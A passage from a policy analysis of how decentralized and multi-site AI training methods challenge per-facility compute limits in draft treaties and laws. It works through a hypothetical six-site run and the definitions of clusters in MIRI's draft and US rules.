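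Also in 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues published scaling laws for DiLoCo, which relate its performance to model size and the number of sites. The method improves predictably as models grow, but gets worse as sites are added. Epoch AI calculates from their results that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would together need about six times as much compute as a single site to reach the same performance.

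*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) introduced the latest version in April 2026, which removes the need for sites to stay synchronized. In earlier versions, sites exchanged data rarely, but every site had to take part in each exchange, and one failure could stop them all. In the new method, each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program waits for a minimum number of learners to send fragments, which can be as low as one, and then waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since the last exchange. A learner that has broken down misses the update and catches up later.

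The researchers trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using either Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners or conventional training. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 per cent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for conventional training. Results were also similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters trained on less data. Decoupled DiLoCo did better when hardware failures were simulated in a system of 1.2 million chips, spending 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that could drop broken parts and continue.

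These benchmark results suggest a smaller loss than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5. The two findings may be compatible, because the team reports that its method does better relative to conventional training as models grow. Averages over about a dozen benchmarks can also hide small losses. The 5-billion-parameter run took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, so it provides little direct evidence about a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

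The method lets learners join or leave during a run, so a list of sites declared at the start may soon be out of date. In one experiment, the number of learners varied between 4 and 16, and the run used the same total compute as four learners would have used but finished in 62 per cent of the time. The method also allows chips of different generations to work on one model, so a treaty clause that defines a run as the work of identical or similar machines would be too narrow.

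### Runs over the public internet

In the largest open test with detailed figures available, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part without approval. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinated the participants, and a program scored their contributions to keep useless or copied work out of the model.

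Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9. Each was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. To compress an update, each participant kept only the largest changes, about one number in 64, and shortened each of these to 2 bits. It recorded what it had left out and added that to later updates. With downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s and uploads to 110 Mbit/s, an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

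Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the same approximation as before. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much data and released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3 per cent. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fully controlled, since the models differ in data and training recipe. The results suggest that a run over the internet can produce a model about as good as an older one of similar size trained in a single cluster.

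The download limits of 20 participants add up to 10 Gbit/s, so the links between them would be below even MIRI's 25 Gbit/s threshold. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, so the average contribution was no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of a run would begin under MIRI's draft. The whole run used nearly 50 times that threshold, or about half the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft would prohibit a run.

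Progress since the first such runs has been quick. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates on up to 14 machines with 112 H100s in total. The machines trained for about 38 minutes, then took 8.3 minutes to exchange updates. Lidin and colleagues point out that the exchange took only 70 seconds for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger.

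Another experiment, DiLoCoX, comes close in size to the worked example of 100 billion parameters. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), its developers partly trained a model with 107 billion parameters while artificially limiting the links between groups of chips to 1 Gbit/s. They reported a speed 357 times that of conventional exchange over the same links, with negligible harm to the training. This is weaker evidence than Covenant-72B because they didn't complete the run and only imitated a slow network.

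Some kinds of training need even less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The machines that generate answers can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect gathered answers for INTELLECT-2 from more than 800 machines, and that these machines used four times as much compute as those that changed the parameters. A treaty that counted only the sites where parameters change would have missed about 80 per cent of the run's compute.

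### What large providers do between their own data centres

Large companies can train across sites more simply because they can pay for private fibre. Google has the longest public record of doing so. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, though the number of sites and the distance between them aren't public. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data-parallel training across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI study, *Power demands of frontier AI training*, reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus.

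Google has also tested low-communication training over greater distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s. As in the worked example, the conventional figure falls between the thresholds in the executive order and the Commerce proposal, while the Decoupled DiLoCo figure is far below every threshold.

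NVIDIA has shown that conventional training can also work across distant sites. It first trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in one data centre, then split the work between two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each. The split run kept more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed, because the software overlapped the traffic between the sites with the traffic inside them. *Multicluster training* notes that NVIDIA now sells networking equipment for this purpose, which its chief executive calls "scale-across".

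Microsoft plans a wide-area network of large AI data centres "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (quoted by Epoch AI). There is less public evidence about what it has trained that way. Dylan Patel, the founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. He inferred from the behaviour of Microsoft and OpenAI that they had worked out how to train across several of them. Patel is an informed outsider, and the article includes no confirmation from either company.

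### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

The main commercial reason for splitting a run is electricity. In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI considered how a company might train with 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest US power plant can supply. It identified 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre near each one, all joined by a 4,800 km fibre network.

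The hypothetical run uses conventional data-parallel training, with an exchange between sites at every step. It would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run at the time. The study assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and steps of about 5 seconds each. To slow training by no more than 5 per cent, the sites have to complete each exchange within a quarter of a second.

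Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance. Light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, about a tenth of the time available, but neighbouring sites would need 6 million Gbit/s between them, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres without chips. Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible and that limits on the power available at one place are unlikely to slow AI development much.

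The study gives several ordinary reasons why a company might spread a training run over distant sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and can more easily find new buyers for several smaller supplies. A company can also expand its network later by adding another site. Other motives, according to Douillard, are using chips that would otherwise stand idle and keeping older chips useful for longer.

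Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus where possible. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and adds links that can fail. A single campus also leaves companies able to use future training methods that need faster communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to turn to networks of sites for runs of more than 10 gigawatts, so treaty drafters should expect the largest runs to normally use several sites.

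Splitting a run of this kind wouldn't necessarily bring each site below a per-facility limit. The 23 sites together would have a capacity of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. If capacity is proportional to power, even the smallest site would have about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, six times the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. A site-by-site count can miss a split run when the sites are small relative to the limit, which depends on how high the limit is as well as how many sites the developer uses.

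### What still limits a split run

Training runs over the public internet remain far smaller than those of the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. At the end of that year, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active internet training network had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

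Epoch AI doubts that internet training by volunteers and small firms will reach the frontier this decade, because they would have to assemble an extraordinary amount of hardware. It considers bandwidth a lesser problem. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's might reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI considers growth on that scale possible.

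How reassuring this is depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the open internet runs are about 200 times too small to reach it, and regulators can concentrate on a few companies with large, visible data centres. If it is MIRI's 10²⁴, a run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would reach it. Epoch AI concludes that internet training limits the reach of any regulation whose enforcement depends on large data centres.

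Spreading a run over many sites makes it less efficient, but this does little to stop a developer from getting around a per-facility limit. Suppose that a treaty allows each facility 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer uses the full allowance at eight facilities, for a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adjusted for the lost efficiency by Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, that is equivalent to a run of about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at one site, more than five times what the drafters may have meant to allow. Under a limit on the whole run, the extra operations would count towards the total, so a developer using many sites would get less effective training within the limit.

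Memory is another limit, because in data-parallel training every site has to hold the whole model, together with the gradients and the optimizer's records, which can take up several times as much space as the parameters. The smallest participant's memory therefore determines how large the model can be, as Macrocosmos, a company that works on distributed training, points out in its announcement *Orion-100B*. Anyone could in principle join the training of Covenant-72B, but participants needed eight B200 chips, which together cost about $50 an hour. This requirement excludes most volunteers, but a data centre with thousands of chips can easily meet it.

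Developers can reduce the memory each site needs by dividing the model, so that each site holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the intermediate results by a factor of up to 100. Macrocosmos has since announced distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Communication becomes relatively less of a burden as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it has to send but quadruples the computation. When a model is divided this way, there might be no complete copy at any single site, so a treaty clause that identifies a run's sites by the copies they hold would miss them.

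## Testing a clause against a run split over six sites

A reviewer can test a draft clause by applying it to one training run and checking which totals exceed the limit. In this hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, on chips that work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must average 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that takes 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of peak capacity, or about 146,000 H100-equivalents.

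The developer rents equal shares of this capacity in six availability zones. Two cloud providers each own one zone in each of the same three countries. To keep the arithmetic simple, each zone is a single site with no other AI chips, and splitting the run does not make it less efficient.

The treaty in the example caps computing capacity at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and computation at 10²⁶ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 used the same two figures, but only as thresholds for reporting. The table applies both limits to each unit a treaty might count.

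| Unit | Capacity in FLOP/s (limit: 10²⁰) | Work in FLOP (limit: 10²⁶) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | Below both |
| Each networked cluster | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ or 1.45 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁶ | Depends on the definition |
| Each country | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Above the work limit only |
| Each provider | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Above the work limit only |
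| The developer | 1.45 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above both |
| The training run | 1.45 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above both |

Each site has 24 per cent of the permitted capacity and does 83 per cent of the permitted work. Inspectors could visit all six, count every chip correctly and find no violation. The developer doesn't need to hide anything either. Each site has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the treaty's limits apply to each site separately rather than to the total across all six.

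*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. This resembles money laundering in which criminals split a large cash deposit into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. The term implies intent, but the arithmetic is the same even if the developer used six sites because none had enough electricity for the whole run.

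Dividing the run by the limit shows how many sites a developer would need. In this example, two sites are enough to stay below the capacity limit. With five sites, each would reach the work limit exactly, so the developer needs six to stay below it. If the drafters lower the limits, the developer needs more sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that 100,000 H100s could be split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each, and that countering this would mean monitoring much smaller data centres. If the run in the example used 20 sites, each would do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A per-site limit low enough to apply to them would also prohibit many single-site runs that the drafters meant to allow.

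Whether the run exceeds the cluster limits depends on how a cluster is defined. The executive order's definition limits a cluster to one data centre, so the run uses six clusters, each below both limits. MIRI's draft also counts chips as one cluster if a network lets them work together, so the six sites form a single cluster above both limits.

All three countries and both providers are below the capacity limit but above the work limit. They are all in violation if exceeding either limit is enough, but none of them is if a violation requires exceeding both. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the clause joins the two limits with "or" or "and".

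The totals for countries and providers also depend on how the developer chooses its sites. If six countries or six providers each hosted one site, each would be below its limit. A limit meant for one run is also too low for a country or a large provider, which may host many runs. Two unrelated runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put either above 10²⁶. Drafters would probably have to set a national limit much higher, perhaps at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is well above the 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP this run would use in each country.

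Only the developer's total and the run's total exceed both limits however many sites there are. The two totals are equal because the developer trains only one model. Training a second would raise the developer's total but not the first run's.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the developer controls six separately incorporated companies, and each rents one site. A limit on each legal person now fails, because each company has only one site's capacity and does only one site's work. A limit on each provider still applies only if it counts all customers together. A limit on the run still applies if the definition of a run doesn't depend on who carries it out.

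California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute by model and sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example is clearly above that threshold. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used or intends to use that much computing power to train the model. Each of the six companies could argue that it used only 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The state could reply that the parent company initiated the training and used the computing power through its subsidiaries.

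SB 53 defines "affiliates" as persons under common control, but uses the term only to add up revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A treaty could add up compute across affiliates in the same way.

Suppose one customer rents all six sites, as in the original example, but one site keeps training for 200 days. Its capacity is still 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a capacity limit doesn't apply however long it runs. Its work passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 120 and ends at 1.7 × 10²⁶, so a per-site work limit does apply. But if the treaty counts work by calendar year, and a new year begins halfway through the run, the site does 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each year and complies.

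If the whole run takes 145 days or more, a single site can do all of it and stay below the capacity limit. A 145-day run would not be unusually long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and software might become obsolete in the meantime.

Finally, suppose that the developer does the same work in six successive stages, each using all six sites. Each stage lasts about 17 days, uses 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced. If the treaty treats each stage as a separate training run, the limit on runs fails. The developer still has 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of capacity and does 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work over the 100 days, so the limits on capacity and total work still apply.

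For a model trained in stages, SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposes a broader count that includes every computation that could have affected the model's output, such as preparing the data or training a larger model that supplied some of it. His count excludes trial models that people examined and discarded.

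MIRI's draft is less clear. It treats training after the initial stage as "post-training" and prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, but it has no explicit rule for adding these runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with no single run above the limit. US and Chinese inspectors could block this, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs their approval. But they could not block stages that each used less than 10²² FLOP, unless the authority treated all the stages as one run.

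### Why some drafts also limit small clusters

A limit on runs works only if the authority finds out about them. A developer that trains on unmonitored chips and declares nothing could exceed the limit without anyone adding up the total. Some drafts therefore also limit the size of unmonitored clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) states that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, and that undetected chips can violate the agreement if their combined compute is above the threshold.

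How well the two limits fit together depends on how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to complete a prohibited run. That time in seconds is W / (C × u), where W is the limit on a run in FLOP, C is the cluster's capacity in FLOP/s and u is the share of peak speed it reaches in practice.

MIRI's draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of peak speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the cluster takes about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which runs need approval. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

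These times are shorter than the 18 days and five years calculated earlier for 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed. The shorter times are more relevant to MIRI's limits because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

In a post about the choice of thresholds, MIRI argues that a run of 730 days would be longer than any before it and might be detected. This reasoning assumes that each cluster works alone. If several clusters train one model together, the time is divided by the number of clusters, apart from efficiency losses.

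| Clusters of 16 H100s working together | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 2 | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| 4 | 1.8 days | 6 months |
| 10 | 18 hours | 73 days |

On these figures, four clusters could complete a prohibited run in the six months that Epoch AI considers a practical maximum. Under a treaty that slowed progress, developers might also accept longer runs, since their chips and methods would take longer to become obsolete.

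MIRI's draft prohibits pooling. Owners can keep small sets of chips unmonitored only if they don't combine or network them into a covered chip cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States also may not break up a larger cluster to escape the definition. Ten pooled clusters would therefore legally count as one undeclared covered cluster. But they would be hard to find, and MIRI concedes that it probably isn't possible to monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that clusters below MIRI's threshold could together exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, and proposes amending the rule on clusters.

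*The Closing Window* (2026) similarly holds that training limits in general work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit aren't dangerous. If developers could train catastrophically dangerous models across individually permitted clusters, the authorities would need more monitoring or further restrictions.

Some critics doubt that any such system can work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Milton Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. This objection is much stronger against a limit of 16 H100s than against the six-site example, whose few, large sites belong to two cloud providers.

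Drafters can leave a wider margin between the two limits. Aguirre's *Appendixes* combine a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training with extra checks on fast-linked clusters that can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster just below that size would need about 79 years to reach the cap, and about 160 such clusters together would need six months. But this margin exists only because the training cap is so high, at a thousand times MIRI's.

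The two limits also have to change together. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty body cut the run limit to a third to compensate, 16 H100s could reach the new limit in about eight months instead of two years. To restore the two years, the treaty body would also have to lower the cluster limit to about five H100s.

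### Questions for a draft clause

- What does the clause count, and among how many of those units would a developer have to divide the six-site run to bring each one below the limit?
- Does the limit apply to capacity, to work or to both, and does a violation require exceeding both?
- Over what period does the clause count work, and can the count start again from zero while training continues?
- If six companies under common control each rent one site, does any total include all six?
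- Does a model's total include earlier stages of training, even if another company carried them out?
- How long would the largest unmonitored cluster need to reach the limit on runs, and how long would ten of them need together?
- Who has all the figures needed to calculate the total?

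## Widening the definition of a cluster

A treaty can keep counting hardware and still cover a training run split across several sites if it defines a cluster broadly enough to include the chips at those sites. Most proposed broader definitions work better against a few large data centres with fast links than against many small sites that exchange data only occasionally. MIRI amended its draft in April 2026 to deal with the small sites.

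### Dropping the single-site condition

The simplest change is to delete the words that tie a cluster to one data centre, as the US Commerce Department did in its proposed rule of September 2024. The proposed rule covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2024). Its introduction mentions only "networking", but because the operative text has "data center networking", a company could argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that a long-distance link between two sites doesn't count. A treaty could avoid this argument by referring to any network connection, whatever its length.

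The rule also measures speed "without sparsity". Sparsity lets chips skip some calculations with zeros, and it doubles the speed that NVIDIA advertises for the H100. Excluding it removes one possible dispute over a factor of two, although the rule still doesn't specify a number format.

In the six-site example, the wider definition produces a single cluster of 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if fast enough links join all the sites. But the duty to report a cluster applies to whoever acquires, develops or comes into possession of it. Each of the two providers possesses only three of the sites, which total 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and it is unclear whether a developer who rents all six has come into possession of them. A clause that lets a cluster cross company boundaries should also specify who must report it.

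The Commerce rule would have burdened very few companies. The department estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Companies would have reported every quarter and included clusters they planned to acquire within six months, so the government would often have known about a cluster before it existed. The burden would have been small mostly because the capacity threshold was high. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the same wording would apply to far more owners.

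### Lowering the bandwidth line

Without a single-site condition, the bandwidth threshold largely determines which sites count as one cluster. MIRI's draft sets it at 25 Gbit/s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centres. Ordinary people and offices would therefore not exceed the threshold by accident.

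Low-communication training can stay below that line, as Covenant-72B's training did at about 10 Gbit/s. A line at 5 Gbit/s would have included that run, but it would also include many unrelated chips. For example, if two universities in different cities each had ten H100s and a 10 Gbit/s internet connection, they could count as one cluster of 20 H100s even if their researchers had never worked together.

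MIRI's measure adds up the bandwidth of all the links, so it works better against large networks than a limit on each link would. At 500 Mbit/s per site, 51 sites would exceed 25 Gbit/s. The draft doesn't specify whether a connection counts at both ends, which would lower the number to 26 sites. It also leaves unclear what the bandwidth "between" two sites is when they are connected only through the public internet.

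A treaty could instead restrict the links themselves. MIRI's draft would let its technical body limit the bandwidth between chips at declared sites, to help distinguish training from answering users' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues consider networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" as a remedy for distributed training, because researchers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. To match that reduction, a 25 Gbit/s threshold would have to fall to 0.25 Gbit/s, which many home connections exceed. Bandwidth is still useful as one of several alternative tests, since it identifies sites that could train together by conventional methods.

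### A test of joint work

The third test in MIRI's definition, "networked to perform workloads together", does not require choosing a number. It covers both the six-site run and Covenant-72B. MIRI points out that its original draft therefore already prohibited unmonitored clusters from pooling their chips for a large run, but adds that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

Joint work is hard to prove from one site because an inspector there sees only part of it. Suppose an inspector finds 12 H100s that are training a language model and sending out a large file every hour. They could be a small part of a prohibited run, or they could be training a small, permitted model while the owner saves backup copies elsewhere. The inspector may not be able to tell which from the equipment, because each site in a data-parallel run does much the same calculations as it would in a run of its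 own. To prove joint work, the inspector needs matching evidence from a second site or from someone who knows about both.

A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring owners to explain, on request, what their chips are doing and which other sites contribute to the work. If an owner refused, an inspector could then establish a violation at one site. Disproving a false explanation would still require outside evidence.

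The test also covers more than training. Suppose a company answers customers' questions with ten H100s in Dublin and ten in Warsaw, and moves requests between them when one site is busy. Those chips perform workloads together, so they form a covered cluster of 20. Replacing "perform workloads together" with "train the same model" would exclude these chips. But it could also exclude machines that only generate answers for reinforcement learning, and such machines did about 80 per cent of the computation for INTELLECT-2. The wording "contribute to the same training run, including by generating data for it" would cover those machines and still exclude the company's chips.

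MIRI's wording doesn't specify a period either. Sites can join and leave during a run, and chips that worked together last month may be idle or working separately when an inspector arrives. A drafter could treat chips as one cluster if they have worked on the same run in the past year.

### Bans on breaking up clusters and moving chips

A size limit gives owners a reason to split up their chips. The owner of 24 H100s could move eight of them to another building after states sign the treaty, leaving one set of 16 and one of eight, neither of which exceeds MIRI's limit. Article V of MIRI's draft makes the split itself a violation.

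Paragraph 2 exempts small sets of chips from monitoring only if owners don't combine them into a covered cluster and the chips are not "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". Paragraph 3 forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid the duty to declare clusters.

These clauses depend heavily on purpose. A company may split a cluster in the same way for an ordinary business reason, such as closing an office or selling a third of its chips. An authority would have to infer the purpose from the timing of the move, internal documents or a pattern of similar moves. Paragraph 3 also applies most naturally to clusters that already exist. A company that buys chips in small lots and installs them at separate sites from the start can argue that it has never broken up a cluster. The authority would then have to show that the sites work together, which brings back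 the problem of evidence. Because paragraph 3 binds states, each government would also need a domestic law to extend the ban to companies.

Two other provisions of Article V don't require proof that anyone meant to evade monitoring. Under paragraph 1, states may not keep AI chips in so many places that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and the technical body can require further consolidation. Under paragraph 6, any planned transfer of AI chips requires at least 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Parties can report emergency transfers for safety or security reasons as soon as practicable. Any other unannounced move violates the agreement, even if the owner had an ordinary business reason for it. Read literally, paragraph 6 covers even a single chip sent for repair. But according to the notes to Article V on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book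 that MIRI's draft accompanies, the treaty doesn't go as far as tracking every small sale. Setting a minimum quantity for transfers under paragraph 6 would remove the inconsistency.

### A lower size limit

The same notes suggest that the limit for unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, eight H100s would need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of runs begins, and four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. But if clusters work together, the lower limit only doubles the number a developer would need to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, from four to eight.

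A standard H100 server contains exactly eight chips, so defining a cluster as "eight or more" chips instead of "more than eight" would cover an isolated server. Many universities and small companies that own one such server would come under the treaty only because of that wording.

MIRI's draft requires states to place covered clusters in declared facilities and monitor them. According to the notes, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. MIRI doesn't consider this too burdensome because cloud customers already work that way, but it might be for a hospital that keeps a server on its premises to protect patient records.

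Enforcement also gets harder as the limit falls. The notes describe data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 as uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 as likely to be quite difficult. MIRI chose 16 partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible. *The Closing Window* treats a lower size limit as a fallback if a memory limit isn't enough, because tracking smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive.

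There is also a case for a higher limit, since a single cluster of 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the six-site example. That case holds only if clusters don't pool their capacity and developers don't find ways to build dangerous models with much less compute.

Drafters could phase the limit in. One schedule in the notes would bring clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, with smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity but also give states more opportunity to hide chips. MIRI's draft also lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it.

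### The memory amendment

MIRI's original definition measured a cluster's size only by its computing capacity. In April 2026 MIRI added "accelerator memory" as a second measure, so the definition now covers a group of chips if either its total capacity or its total memory is above that of 16 H100s. MIRI gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 GB, or 80 GB each. The three tests for a networked cluster stay the same.

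Accelerator memory holds the numbers an AI chip is working on. Most large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed very close to the processor. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, HBM often moves data several times faster than conventional DDR and GDDR memory. This lets the processor work at full capacity instead of waiting for data.

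Rahman, who works at MIRI, points out that earlier reporting thresholds and proposals measured clusters only by their computing speed. Clusters of the same measured size can therefore have very different amounts of memory, because slower chips can have as much memory as fast ones. For example, 32 chips with half the speed of an H100 and the same 80 GB of memory count as 16 H100-equivalents, but together they have 2,560 GB, twice as much as 16 H100s.

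#### Why memory restricts the model

Each site in a data-parallel run needs enough memory to train the whole model. A common method uses 2 bytes for each parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimizer's records. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB holds at most 80 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that the amendment reduces the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to roughly 91 billion, which implies about 14 bytes per parameter.

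A developer who wants to use more compute than suits a model small enough for one site can either train that model on far more data than is efficient or divide a larger model among several sites. Dividing the model requires more sites, which have to exchange intermediate results as well as updates. Compressing the intermediate results makes the training less effective.

The memory limit would do little against a training run just above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would mainly make much larger runs less efficient. Rahman's model of efficiency draws on Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose results suggest using about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter. At that ratio, and with six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 91 billion parameters takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10²⁵ FLOP, the most efficient size would be about 290 billion parameters, three times what one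 site could hold.

The limit is a greater obstacle for designs such as DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token and so needs a lot of memory relative to its compute. At 14 bytes each, its 671 billion parameters would take up about 9,400 GB, seven times the limit, although its training used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

Lowering both size limits to the level of eight H100s would strengthen the effect. A site with 640 GB of memory could hold about 45 billion parameters, an efficient size for a training run of only about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the memory limit would start to hinder runs well below the prohibited level.

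#### Estimates of its effect

MIRI's announcement says the amendment "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also estimates about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, but puts the cost increase at only about 50 per cent. The two may describe different training runs, because the paper's cost figure is for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and the announcement doesn't define "frontier-scale". For a drafter who needs one figure, the paper's is the better choice because it specifies the run.

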